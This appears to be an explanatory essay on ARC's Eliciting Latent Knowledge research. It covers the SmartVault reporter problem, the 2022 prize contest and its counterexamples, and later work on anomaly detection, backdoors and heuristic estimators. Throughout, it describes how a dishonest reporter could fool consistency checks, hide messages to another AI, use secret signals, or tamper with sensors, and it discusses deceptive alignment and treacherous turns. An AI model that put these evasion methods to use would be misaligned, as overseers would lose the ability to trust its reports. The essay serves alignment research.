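Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the human simulator's individual answers look reasonable but their overall pattern reveals that it is simulating a human. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. For some action sequences, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. Some of these sequences have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera, and assigns tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. People can notice X but don't understand what it does, so they still assign tampering a probability of 1 per cent.

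When X is present, the direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, which are 49 per cent for tampering and 1 per cent for a successful defence of the diamond. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent. The diamond will appear safe if either happens, and the probability of that is about 50 per cent.

The human simulator gets its answer in two steps:

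1. It takes the predicted video from the predictor, which shows a safe diamond about half the time.
2. It explains each video as a person would. By the human's probabilities, the diamond appears safe in 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99 per cent of cases. So when it does appear safe, the probability of tampering is 1 / 1.99, or about 50 per cent, and so is the probability that the SmartVault stopped the robber. The probability of both is 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.5 per cent.

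When the video shows no diamond, a person concludes that neither tampering nor a successful defence happened. The overall probabilities are therefore the results of the second step multiplied by the 50 per cent chance that the diamond appears safe. This gives 25 per cent for tampering, 25 per cent for a successful defence, and about 0.25 per cent for both. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent for both, but that is the probability given that the diamond appears safe. The correction strengthens their point, because if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, which is 25 times the human simulator's figure.

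The human simulator reports a strong negative correlation because a person who has found one explanation for the safe-looking diamond no longer needs a second. The direct translator reports no correlation. In a real SmartVault, tampering and defence might not be independent, for example because there are only enough resources for one. But the human simulator would still report a more negative correlation than the direct translator whenever people underestimate how often X leads to a safe-looking diamond.

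If people overestimate how often the diamond appears safe, the error goes the other way. Suppose they think tampering and a successful defence each happen half the time, so the diamond should appear safe in 75 per cent of cases, but the predictor predicts this in only 10 per cent. By the same calculation, the human simulator gives each event a probability of 6.7 per cent and both together 3.3 per cent, which is a strong positive correlation. The consistency check therefore has to estimate whether people expect a safe-looking diamond too often or too rarely, and penalize the corresponding correlation. It can do this by asking the reporter about X, tampering, the diamond's safety and its appearance in many randomly chosen cases.

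### Learning to look consistent

The breaker now proposes a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and adjusts them to remove the telltale correlations. In the SmartVault example, it could report a 29.3 per cent probability of tampering, the same for a successful defence, and 8.6 per cent for both. The two events then look independent, and the diamond still appears safe in 29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6 = 50 per cent of cases, which matches the predictor's estimate. The reporter passes the check, even though its figure for a successful defence is almost 30 times the true probability of 1 per cent.

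To adjust each correlation in the right direction, this reporter has to determine whether people expect a safe-looking diamond too often or too rarely. It could do this by running the predictor on many cases, but that might take more time than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could instead find people's mistakes with an intermediate model, slightly better than the human's. If the human's net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, running the intermediate model a million times would take 500,000 times less computation than running the predictor once.

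More generally, Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest reporter can always pass the consistency checks. If none could, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people usually need other preferences, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an extreme example. A natural check requires that translating a board and then advancing it by the human's rules give the same result as advancing the board by the real rules and then translating it. A translation that turns every board into an empty grid always passes, because an empty grid stays empty. The labels would expose this translation, but it shows that consistency can guarantee little without them.

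This is the least complete of the five counterexamples. The breaker disputes the assumption that looking consistent takes more work than being honest, but only sketches how the dishonest reporter would make its adjustments. Christiano and colleagues say that a careful refutation would require writing out both the checks and the cheating algorithm and verifying that the reporter achieves a low loss. The counterexample casts doubt on one type of check, but they call their general argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some other check would give the direct translator a large advantage.

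### Extracting a translator from a dishonest reporter

A penalty could be useful even if honesty isn't quite the best strategy under it. The reporter that stops early contains a direct translator and a shortcut that sometimes gives false answers. If training reliably produced such reporters, people could try to separate the translator from the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues think this might solve the hardest part of the problem, finding any task that a model can't do well without learning direct translation.

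The report proposes combining the penalties with imitative generalization, in which people adopt whatever information helps them predict best. A person with AI assistants would try to get the lowest possible loss, including the penalty, and training would search for information that helps them do so. That information might include a direct translator and a list of time-saving tricks. To get an honest answer, people would ask the same person to use the translator without the tricks.

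This would require penalties strong enough that even a dishonest reporter typically needs to know how to translate. Christiano and colleagues consider such penalties plausible but put the probability below 50 per cent. The method would also have to find tricks in a form people could use, which might take more resources than letting gradient descent build them directly into a reporter.

Another of their ideas is to shorten the direct translator by leaving part of it unspecified. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, a reporter doesn't have to store the exact arrangement that makes a diamond. It could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and then search for an arrangement that fits. This might make the predictor and direct translator together simpler than the predictor and human simulator, even when the predictor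 is simple. But the search could also fill the gap with a human simulator, so the proposal still needs a family of functions that excludes it. They were most excited about a vaguer proposal to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

Christiano and colleagues initially thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. After trying these penalties, they thought several of them could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty, since there might only be many separate technical ones. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

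## The prize contest and the counterexamples to its submissions

Christiano and his colleagues had so far acted as both the builder, who proposes solutions, and the breaker, who looks for counterexamples. In January 2022, ARC invited anyone to act as the builder and offered prizes for proposals, while its own researchers continued as the breaker.

### What an entry had to do

An entry could win a prize without solving ELK, but it had to specify a training strategy that handled every counterexample the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published so far, so that the breaker would have to add something new to the test case. ARC promised $5,000 for any such strategy. It reserved $50,000 for one that it hadn't considered before and that seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that came with a new counterexample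 or made the problem clearer.

ARC didn't want to reward only ideas that were new to it, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a January 2022 essay, describes the contest as mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

ARC condensed its counterexamples into nine features of a hypothetical world in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. Six come from the rounds of the ELK report. For example, the direct translation can be arbitrarily complicated, and the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. The other three are that some tampering looks innocent to people, that it may be impossible to reveal afterwards, and that it may have nothing recognizable in common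 with tampering people would notice. A strategy had to work in a world with all nine features, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might also add a counterexample to the list by publishing it in the comments, and later entries then had to handle it too. ARC first planned to evaluate entries until the end of January, then extended the deadline to 10 February and again to 15 February.

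ARC told entrants that it was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure. It advised anyone proposing such a penalty to work through at least one concrete case with all nine features and check that the penalty favoured the direct translator.

### More sensors and more experiments

Several people had already responded to the ELK report with ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave four of them retroactive prizes: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. In ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replied to ideas from Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Rohin Shah. He claimed only that the failures he described were possible, and did not estimate how likely they were.

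The simplest idea is to install a second set of sensors that the predictor never has to predict, and to show their readings to people before they label a case. Christiano worries that a human simulator could predict the readings of all the sensors and then say what a person would infer from them. It may easily find out about the extra sensors, either by detecting them or by learning what the owner has done in the past. Even if it can't establish that a sensor exists, it can predict what the sensor would show and simulate a person who sees that reading.

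A more ambitious version trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. People could then ask about any number of sensors that nobody has installed. But every sensor in the training data exists, so the model might instead learn to predict what reading would appear given that someone entered this description into the dataset. If it infers that no such sensor exists, it may predict as though something odd has happened to the dataset, and that prediction won't indicate what the sensor would have shown.

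Some tampering might also defeat every sensor. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. More realistically, an AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. A correct prediction of what a hypothetical sensor would have shown might then be a false reading, because the AI would have tampered with that sensor too.

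A recipient of a retroactive prize disputed this in the comments on the contest, arguing that a separate AI could supply instructions for building each sensor and that the predictor could treat the construction as part of the situation. The commenter thought the number of ways to sense something was large but finite, and that a small enough sensor would detect the tiny machines before they had all become active. The commenter asked anyone who disagreed to give a specific example of something bad that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect. Christiano's post puts the burden of proof on the builder to show that a worry is impossible, though the commenter's demand would be reasonable in an ordinary argument.

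People could also run experiments afterwards to check whether something is wrong. This fails if the AI has tampered with the equipment that would carry out or record the experiment. An AI that proposes experiments could also tamper with the equipment during the experiment, producing convincing evidence of a problem that didn't exist.

Counting the steps an AI needs to produce suspicious evidence can fail to distinguish a tampered room from an untouched one, because more extensive tampering can take longer to undo. Suppose that an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering and that undoing this takes N steps. Undoing a 200-step attempt takes only 10 steps, far fewer than tampering from scratch. But undoing a 5,100-step attempt takes 500 steps, and in that time the AI could have faked the evidence in an untouched room, so the room with the most tampering would look the safest.

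The last idea relies on similarities between covert and visible tampering. If an AI has to choose what a hacked camera will show, a small change to its actions might make the camera show something physically impossible, and people would notice. In Christiano's counterexample, the AI's first action is to record a fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and install a device that cuts the power to its motors if it deviates from them. Changing action 34,279 then prevents the tampering instead of making it visible.

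### Who won

ARC evaluated the entries received before 14 January as a first round. It received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The announcement refers to eight winners but lists only seven different names. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

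By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. In March it reported in *ELK prize results* that it had awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeat them.

### Strategies that earned an honourable mention

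If two cases produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one of them, only the direct translator's answers will differ. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's reporter uses that internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 1 per cent chance of theft, the reporter reports a theft in one case out of a hundred, using some arbitrary detail of the predictor to select the case. Its answers vary a great deal, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is there. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only an honourable mention.

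Another group of proposals tries to detect whether a reporter contains a model of human beliefs. One method is to train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal computation. Another is to measure how much the reporter must change to become a good predictor of people. The breaker responds with a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as the unscrambled one but is useless for any other task. Scrambling also defeats a proposal from two entrants to penalize a reporter if a small change would make it work with many different predictors.

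A commenter doubted that scrambling could be done with few computing resources. According to Wikipedia figures the commenter quoted, researchers in 2017 needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to scramble a program that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. ARC replied that if strong scrambling is possible at all, it multiplies a program's size by no more than a constant factor. The breaker can always choose a world in which direct translation takes more computation than scrambling adds. The commenter granted that this was enough for a counterexample, but still expected that people could detect a scrambled simulator in practice.

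### Strategies that won prizes

Proposals in the largest family train a reporter to be useful to a second AI, which might, for example, try to guess the predictor's activations (the numbers that pass through its network) from the reporter's answers. An honest description of the world should help with this, unlike random answers. Entrants in this family included Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong, and a team of Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar.

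The general counterexample is that the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its answers, which would make the answers useful without making them true. ARC thought the simplest forms of this were almost always available, so entries that overlooked them received an honourable mention. ARC gave prizes to entrants who had blocked these simple forms, so that the breaker had to make a further pessimistic assumption about the world to defeat their strategies.

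Sam Marks is the only winner ARC lists for a strategy based on continuity. In the example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. He takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, he is fast enough to do it between two frames of the video. Very little changes in the world between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times, then reports it safe on the tenth. A penalty could discourage such jumps.

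This penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's activations have changed. In the breaker's world, the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the activations but reverses what they mean, so the direct translator's answers change more abruptly than the human simulator's. The entrant could ask for a predictor that represents the world more smoothly, but even a smooth change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

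Six listed winners, including Jacob Hilton, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis, limited which of the predictor's activations a reporter can use. This extends the ELK report's penalty on reporters that depend on later results. ARC separates three versions:

- The reporter chooses what to read in each case, and pays a penalty for reading more. Sometimes it takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine the truth, so the reporter will be dishonest in those cases.
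- The reporter may read only a small fixed set of activations for each question. But the predictor may store facts in the order in which it notices them, and then nobody can know in advance where to find the diamond.
- Each reporter sees a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections are enough for translating but not for simulating a human. If the human simulator needs far fewer activations, nearly every selection that allows honest answers will also allow dishonest ones.

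Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed compressing the predictor's state first, as did an anonymous contestant called P. A separate model would keep enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video. In the counterexample, that model works out which worlds a person would consider possible and stores only a short code for one of them. The code can be extremely short because it omits everything that has no meaning for people, but it also reproduces their mistakes. ARC wasn't sure that the model could do this with a feasible amount of computation, and admitted that the strategy seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder.

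Abram Demski's strategy tests a reporter by changing what the predictor believes:

1. A person questions the reporter and chooses a different answer to one of the questions, such as "the diamond is gone".
2. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give this answer.
3. It recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on what has changed.
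4. The person asks more questions and judges whether the new answers fit together.

The breaker's reporter treats one fixed part of the predictor as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "assume the diamond is gone", and answers as a person who assumed this would. The procedure will select this alteration because it is a tiny change, and all the resulting answers will sound plausible.

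Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed starting with a simple predictor and training a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful ones. Each reporter is penalized only for how much it differs from the one before. Suppose a human simulator takes 100 units of complexity and each new predictor adds 5 units to the direct translator. After 40 steps the direct translator has grown by 200 units, so an ordinary complexity penalty would favour the human simulator. But at each step, updating the direct translator adds only 5 units, while switching to the human simulator adds 100, so the sequential penalty favours the direct translator. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, since they expect a system that is honest early in training to need only small updates to stay honest.

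The breaker describes a predictor that begins to use a fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that reasoned about moving objects might start to reason about individual cells as well. It can give the new method very little weight at first, so its predictions change gradually. The direct translator still needs a complete translation of the new method at once. If this takes 300 units, training will instead add the human simulator, which takes only 100. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

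In the final prize-winning family of proposals, the predictor gets help from an AI that reasons with human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, the helper works out what follows, and the reporter translates the result back. A human simulator gains nothing from this, because it has to do the helper's work itself before it can describe the situation. But a dishonest reporter may do better by describing an imaginary room with a computer in the corner that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and adding that a great deal depends on the output. The helper would then work on that calculation, and the description would have almost no connection with the real room.

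### Ideas that didn't qualify

Some entrants proposed training several reporters and keeping the ones that agree. This helps only if some of them are direct translators, and ARC thinks getting even one would be most of the achievement. If training favours a particular kind of human simulator, many of the reporters will be that kind and will agree with each other. Christiano and colleagues gave the opposite advice for an emergency, which was to heed a frightening answer even if only one reporter gives it.

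Other entrants proposed training the reporter in simulations, where the true answer is always available. ARC objected that nobody can build a wide range of simulations realistic enough for honesty to carry over to the real world. If developers instead trained a model to act as the simulator, they would have to solve ELK to find out what that model knows.

Rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. This reporter bases its answers on what a person would conclude after seeing the whole video, so its answers fit the person's picture of the world and lead to good predictions.

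### A disputed ruling

P received an honourable mention for another entry, the fifth of P's submissions, and argued in the comments on the results that no known counterexample defeated it. The entry reverses the usual direction. Instead of training a reporter to produce answers from activations, it trains a generator to produce activations from a question and its answer. To answer a question Q, one then compares the possible answers A by how well each explains the predictor's actual activations z:

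P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

Suppose people initially give "the diamond is safe" a probability of 90 per cent and "the diamond is gone" 10 per cent. If the generator assigns the actual activations a probability a thousand times higher when the diamond is gone, the odds become about 111 to 1 that it is gone, and that is the answer given.

P expected a penalty on computation to make the generator honest. Given the answer "a diamond", an honest generator can directly produce the predictor's representation of a diamond. A generator that models human beliefs must first work out all the situations in which a person would give this answer, including those with a screen in front of the camera. This extra work doesn't help in training, where the answers are correct.

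ARC had grouped the entry with reporters that help a second AI, and the counterexample to that group is hidden messages. P objected that the generator's score depends on how accurately it reproduces the distribution of activations, so hiding extra information would only lower the score. Christiano replied in the comments on ARC's results that he might have misunderstood the proposal and had certainly misremembered it. He offered a different counterexample, but it depended on details that P had not intended. After several more attempts to work out what the proposal was, he realized that he had been looking at P's second submission and hadn't noticed how similar the fifth was.

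Christiano then agreed that the idea seemed more promising than proposals that hidden messages defeat. His new counterexample was a generator that fills in the predictor's state step by step, assuming the person's answer is correct. If it generates covert tampering before it determines what happens to the diamond, the person was probably fooled, so the generator stops relying on the answer. "The diamond is safe" would then fit a tampered camera and a missing diamond quite well.

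He said this was not yet a formal description. P answered that a generator gains nothing from this behaviour in training, where people are always right, and asked for pseudocode. P later withdrew the comment. Neither of them showed what the generator would learn.

Under the contest's rules, the fifth entry deserved at least $5,000 if defeating it required a new counterexample. ARC's original ruling relied on a counterexample that did not apply. Christiano replaced it with one that arguably wasn't new, since he compared it to the ELK report's counterexample about reporters that know what people will believe before they know the truth. This probably made little difference to the prize money, because P had won a prize for another entry and ARC did not give separate prizes for each submission. When ARC announced the results, it said that it had certainly made mistakes and did not plan to correct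 them.

### Whether outsiders could apply the standard

To judge the contest, ARC had to decide when two counterexamples were the same, which was never necessary in the original game. The question came up for proposals in which the reporter chooses which activations to read. The counterexample to these proposals had the same structure as one in the ELK report but was technically different. ARC called it ambiguous whether such entries should win, though most of them contained other elements that settled the question.

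One contestant proposed training reporters "not to deceive us" by starting with an evaluator called H₁, who is easy to fool, and severely punishing the reporter whenever it deceived H₁. Training would continue with slightly better evaluators up to human level, H₁₀₀. The organizers replied that the reporter might learn to simulate H₁₀₀ from the start. The contestant asked how it could do this without ever having seen H₁₀₀'s answers. The organizers answered that, in the worst case, training might happen to find that ability more easily than honest translation, and the builder had to show that it wouldn't. The contestant responded that it was the organizers' game and they could make the rules.

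This reply follows the published rules, but it shows how much the builder has to prove. The breaker can assume that a reporter has a convenient ability, while the builder needs an argument about what training will and won't find. ARC did sometimes excuse the builder from answering a counterexample. One commenter worried that copies of an AI could defeat consistency checks by leaving hints for each other in their surroundings. ARC accepted that this might defeat all the ELK report's proposals, but said that an entry with no other known weakness would definitely win $50,000. It called the choice of which counterexamples to work on first "a complicated aesthetic judgment".

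Outsiders learned the method fairly quickly. Of the 25 people in the first round, seven won prizes and Karnofsky would have won one. A contestant who didn't win proposed training a deliberate human simulator and penalizing the reporter for using similar parts of the predictor or a similar amount of computation. The same contestant then gave a counterexample like those the breaker gives throughout the ELK report, in which the reporter wastes computation and reads irrelevant activations to look different from the simulator.

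The standard was harder to apply in unclear cases, even for insiders. When someone asked about the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors, Ajeya Cotra, who had co-written the ELK report, said she wasn't confident she understood that part very well. Entrants could email ARC an outline and ask whether it was on the right track, so ARC's help also contributed to their success. ARC described many of its rulings as fuzzy judgment calls and its standards as slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest. The contest suggests that people can learn to construct strategies and counterexamples from the written rules but still need ARC to settle disputes.

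### Why the entries were so similar

The number and quality of submissions surprised ARC, and some contained perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it. But most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it wrote that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be". Of the 29 winning entries that ARC lists by family, 16 involve training a reporter to help a second AI.

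Many entrants arrived at the same few ideas, all of which failed. This may be a sign that the problem has a real obstacle, but it would be stronger evidence if people who knew only the problem had arrived at the same strategies. The entrants had read the same report, with the same diamond and Bayes nets, and instructions on the contest page to concentrate on the structure of the model. Selection also made the winners look more alike than the entries as a whole. The early ideas that Christiano answered mostly concerned sensors and experiments, and later entrants still submitted such ideas, but none of the prize-winning families is about sensors.

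The counterexamples are also similar, and this is harder to attribute to the contestants. In one family of proposals after another, the breaker starts with the human simulator and adds something small, such as random choices, scrambling or a secret signal. The result is still shorter and faster than the direct translator, because the nine features allow the gap between the two to be as large as the breaker likes. So a strategy that only adds a fixed amount to the length or running time of a dishonest reporter will always fail in some world. A successful strategy would have to make that amount grow with the length and running time of the direct translator.

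That does constrain worst-case strategies, but it follows from an assumption ARC built into the contest. The entries provide no evidence about how large the gap is in actual networks. One commenter thought ARC was wrong to demand a worst-case solution. Many different models can fit the same data, so choosing the right one requires some assumption about their structure, and a method that has to work for every model can't make that kind of assumption.

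Xu disagreed that it was time to relax the problem. He wanted to keep looking for a worst-case solution until somebody found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why no such solution could exist. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick after about nine months of work, but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

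## ARC's later work: explaining a model's behaviour instead of training a reporter

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues wanted to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent, and to prefer reporters whose answers are consistent for the right reasons. This idea survived mainly because it was too vague for the breaker to attack.

The SmartVault case with the suspicious correlation shows the difference. The direct translator's figures for tampering and for a successful defence look independent because nothing in the predictor connects the two events, while the breaker's last reporter adjusts its figures until they look independent. A check that compares only the figures accepts both reporters, but one that could compare the reasons behind them might reject the dishonest reporter.

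Such a check requires an exact definition of what counts as a reason. A mathematical proof would be exact enough, but nobody can prove much about why a large neural network behaves as it does. ARC therefore looked for a weaker kind of argument that a computer could still evaluate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) set out the problem, which ARC described as "currently central to our approach" to ELK. ARC came to call these weaker arguments heuristic explanations. It also switched from trying to explain a reporter's consistency to trying to explain the behaviour of the model itself.

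### Estimates that can change

Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A is true if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and B is true if x₁ or x₃ is 1. Each of them fails only when two bits are both 0, so each is true 75 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about how A and B are related can still guess how often both are true, by multiplying:

0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 per cent

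Then she notices that x₁ appears in both. Half the time x₁ is 1, which makes A and B true together. The other half of the time, both are true only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, which happens in a quarter of those cases. So the answer is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

Her first figure was a sensible guess given what she had noticed, and she corrected it by noticing something else, without trying any random bits. Her first guess followed the presumption of independence, the rule that two quantities should be treated as unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise.

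Mathematicians often reason like this about statements they can't prove. A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because it leaves out the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, Christiano and colleagues report that all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent. But without a proof, nobody can rule out a further consideration that changes it completely.

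ARC wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that handles heuristic arguments as reliably as a proof checker handles proofs. A proof checker can't settle a statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator would always give a best guess and revise it as people supplied more arguments.

Bad estimators are easy to write. Suppose an estimator uses only proven upper and lower bounds and returns their midpoint. Let A and B be complicated quantities that nobody can prove anything about except that each is either 0 or 1. The estimator gives ½ for A × B, because the product lies between 0 and 1. It also gives ½ for "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither". Exactly one of these four cases must be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the estimator's add up to 2.

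Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, irrelevant arguments should make no difference, and it should respect proofs. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because if two overlooked correlations cancel out, pointing out only one makes the estimate worse.

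A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate from 10 to 12, its estimate should already be 12.

### Looking right for the wrong reason

The main use ARC had in mind was mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano presented as an approach to ELK in November 2022. Applied to the SmartVault, it has three steps:

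1. Take many ordinary cases in which the screen shows a diamond, and find an explanation of why it does.
2. When the system considers a new plan that would also lead to a picture of a diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture.
3. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

In the miniature Bayes net, the screen normally shows a diamond because nobody has taken it and the camera works. After the innocent-looking sequence corrupts the camera, the screen still shows a diamond, but the picture no longer depends on the theft node, so the normal explanation doesn't apply.

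This method has no reporter and gives no answers in language, so there are no labelled answers for a human simulator to match. It also doesn't require anyone to find which part of the predictor means "diamond", because it compares mechanisms without translating them. It would still warn the SmartVault's owner about plans that only look good, which is what the owner most needs. But the owner would not learn from the warning what happened to the diamond, and could not ask follow-up questions.

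The method also depends on the ordinary cases being honest. If the AI had already been tampering with the camera in those cases, tampering would be part of the normal explanation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post, therefore asks for cameras good enough that the SmartVault can fool them only by deliberately trying to. It then combines two detectors. C gives 1 if an outcome looks catastrophic and 0 if it looks fine, and A gives 1 if the outcome looks fine for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model to make the average of the following as small as possible:

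max{C, A}

A model could then no longer do well by fooling C, because an outcome that fooled C would set off A.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed anomaly detection as a way to warn of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has behaved well suddenly stops. Three years later, Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view of the agenda, describes anomaly detection as a potential solution to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it expects this to serve some other aim. But he adds that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is working first on explaining why models perform well at all, which anomaly detection would need anyway.

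### Backdoors, rare failures and coincidences

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, with formal verification, which proves that programs behave as intended. Its publications that year addressed separate parts of the problem.

One paper concerned backdoors. An attacker alters a model so that it behaves differently on one secret input, the trigger, and almost exactly as before everywhere else. A defender gets the altered model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. This resembles the problem of recognizing when a deceptive model stops pretending. ARC's researchers required the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, since otherwise the defender would have no chance. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions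 that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble the program so thoroughly that the alteration can't be found.

A second paper was about low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something so rare that random inputs would probably never trigger it. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change.

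ARC tested several methods for estimating how often a particular unlikely word would be the top prediction of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers had one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs leading to that word did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and then plain sampling. ARC is more interested in the extrapolation methods, because a search may never find the input that makes a capable model misbehave.

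The third line of work concerned ARC's no-coincidence principle, the belief that a sufficiently surprising fact about a mathematical object always has an explanation. All of this work rests on that belief. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had asked why people are often confident in statements nobody has proved. In 2025, ARC took up his question and proposed a precise version of the principle for computer circuits.

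A reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so there should be about 2ⁿ such cases. With n = 10, that is about a thousand cases among a million inputs, and the chance of finding none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. If a circuit has none, something about its structure must be responsible.

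ARC conjectured, but did not prove, that there is a fast checking program with two properties. For every circuit that has no such case, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. The advice is weaker than a proof because the program may occasionally accept a circuit wrongly.

### The matching sampling principle

By its own account, ARC still had no standard for judging its estimates, but it adopted one in 2025. The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run the model on many random inputs and take the mean. *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimate based on the model's structure should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

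For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands that the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the three to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas treating the model as a black box would require about 10¹⁸ samples.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an estimator starts with a rough argument that a model's average output is 0, then tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, unless someone gives it an explanation of why the output is always 1. A deceptive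 model would also behave well on every input that anyone tried, which is a reason for the rule even though this answer looks perverse.

In the matching sampling principle, the explanation is a string of advice, π, whose length is at most proportional to the number of the model's parameters. For every model of a given design, some π should allow the estimator to meet two conditions, where 1/ε² is the number of samples it has to compete with:

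running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time to run the model once)

squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the model's output)

With 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01. The estimator can then take roughly as long as 10,000 runs, and it must be as accurate as the average of those runs.

As it stands, this version is trivially true, because π could simply contain the answer. *Competing with sampling* fixes this by adding a randomly chosen question, c, that π can't be tailored to. The estimator has to match sampling on average over all such questions, so π has to describe the model and not just one of its outputs. Another version requires that an algorithm running alongside training can find π in about the time training takes. At worst this would roughly double the resources needed, which the post calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The ELK report had called for extra resource use that would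 ideally grow more slowly than the unaligned model's.

### What the estimates have achieved

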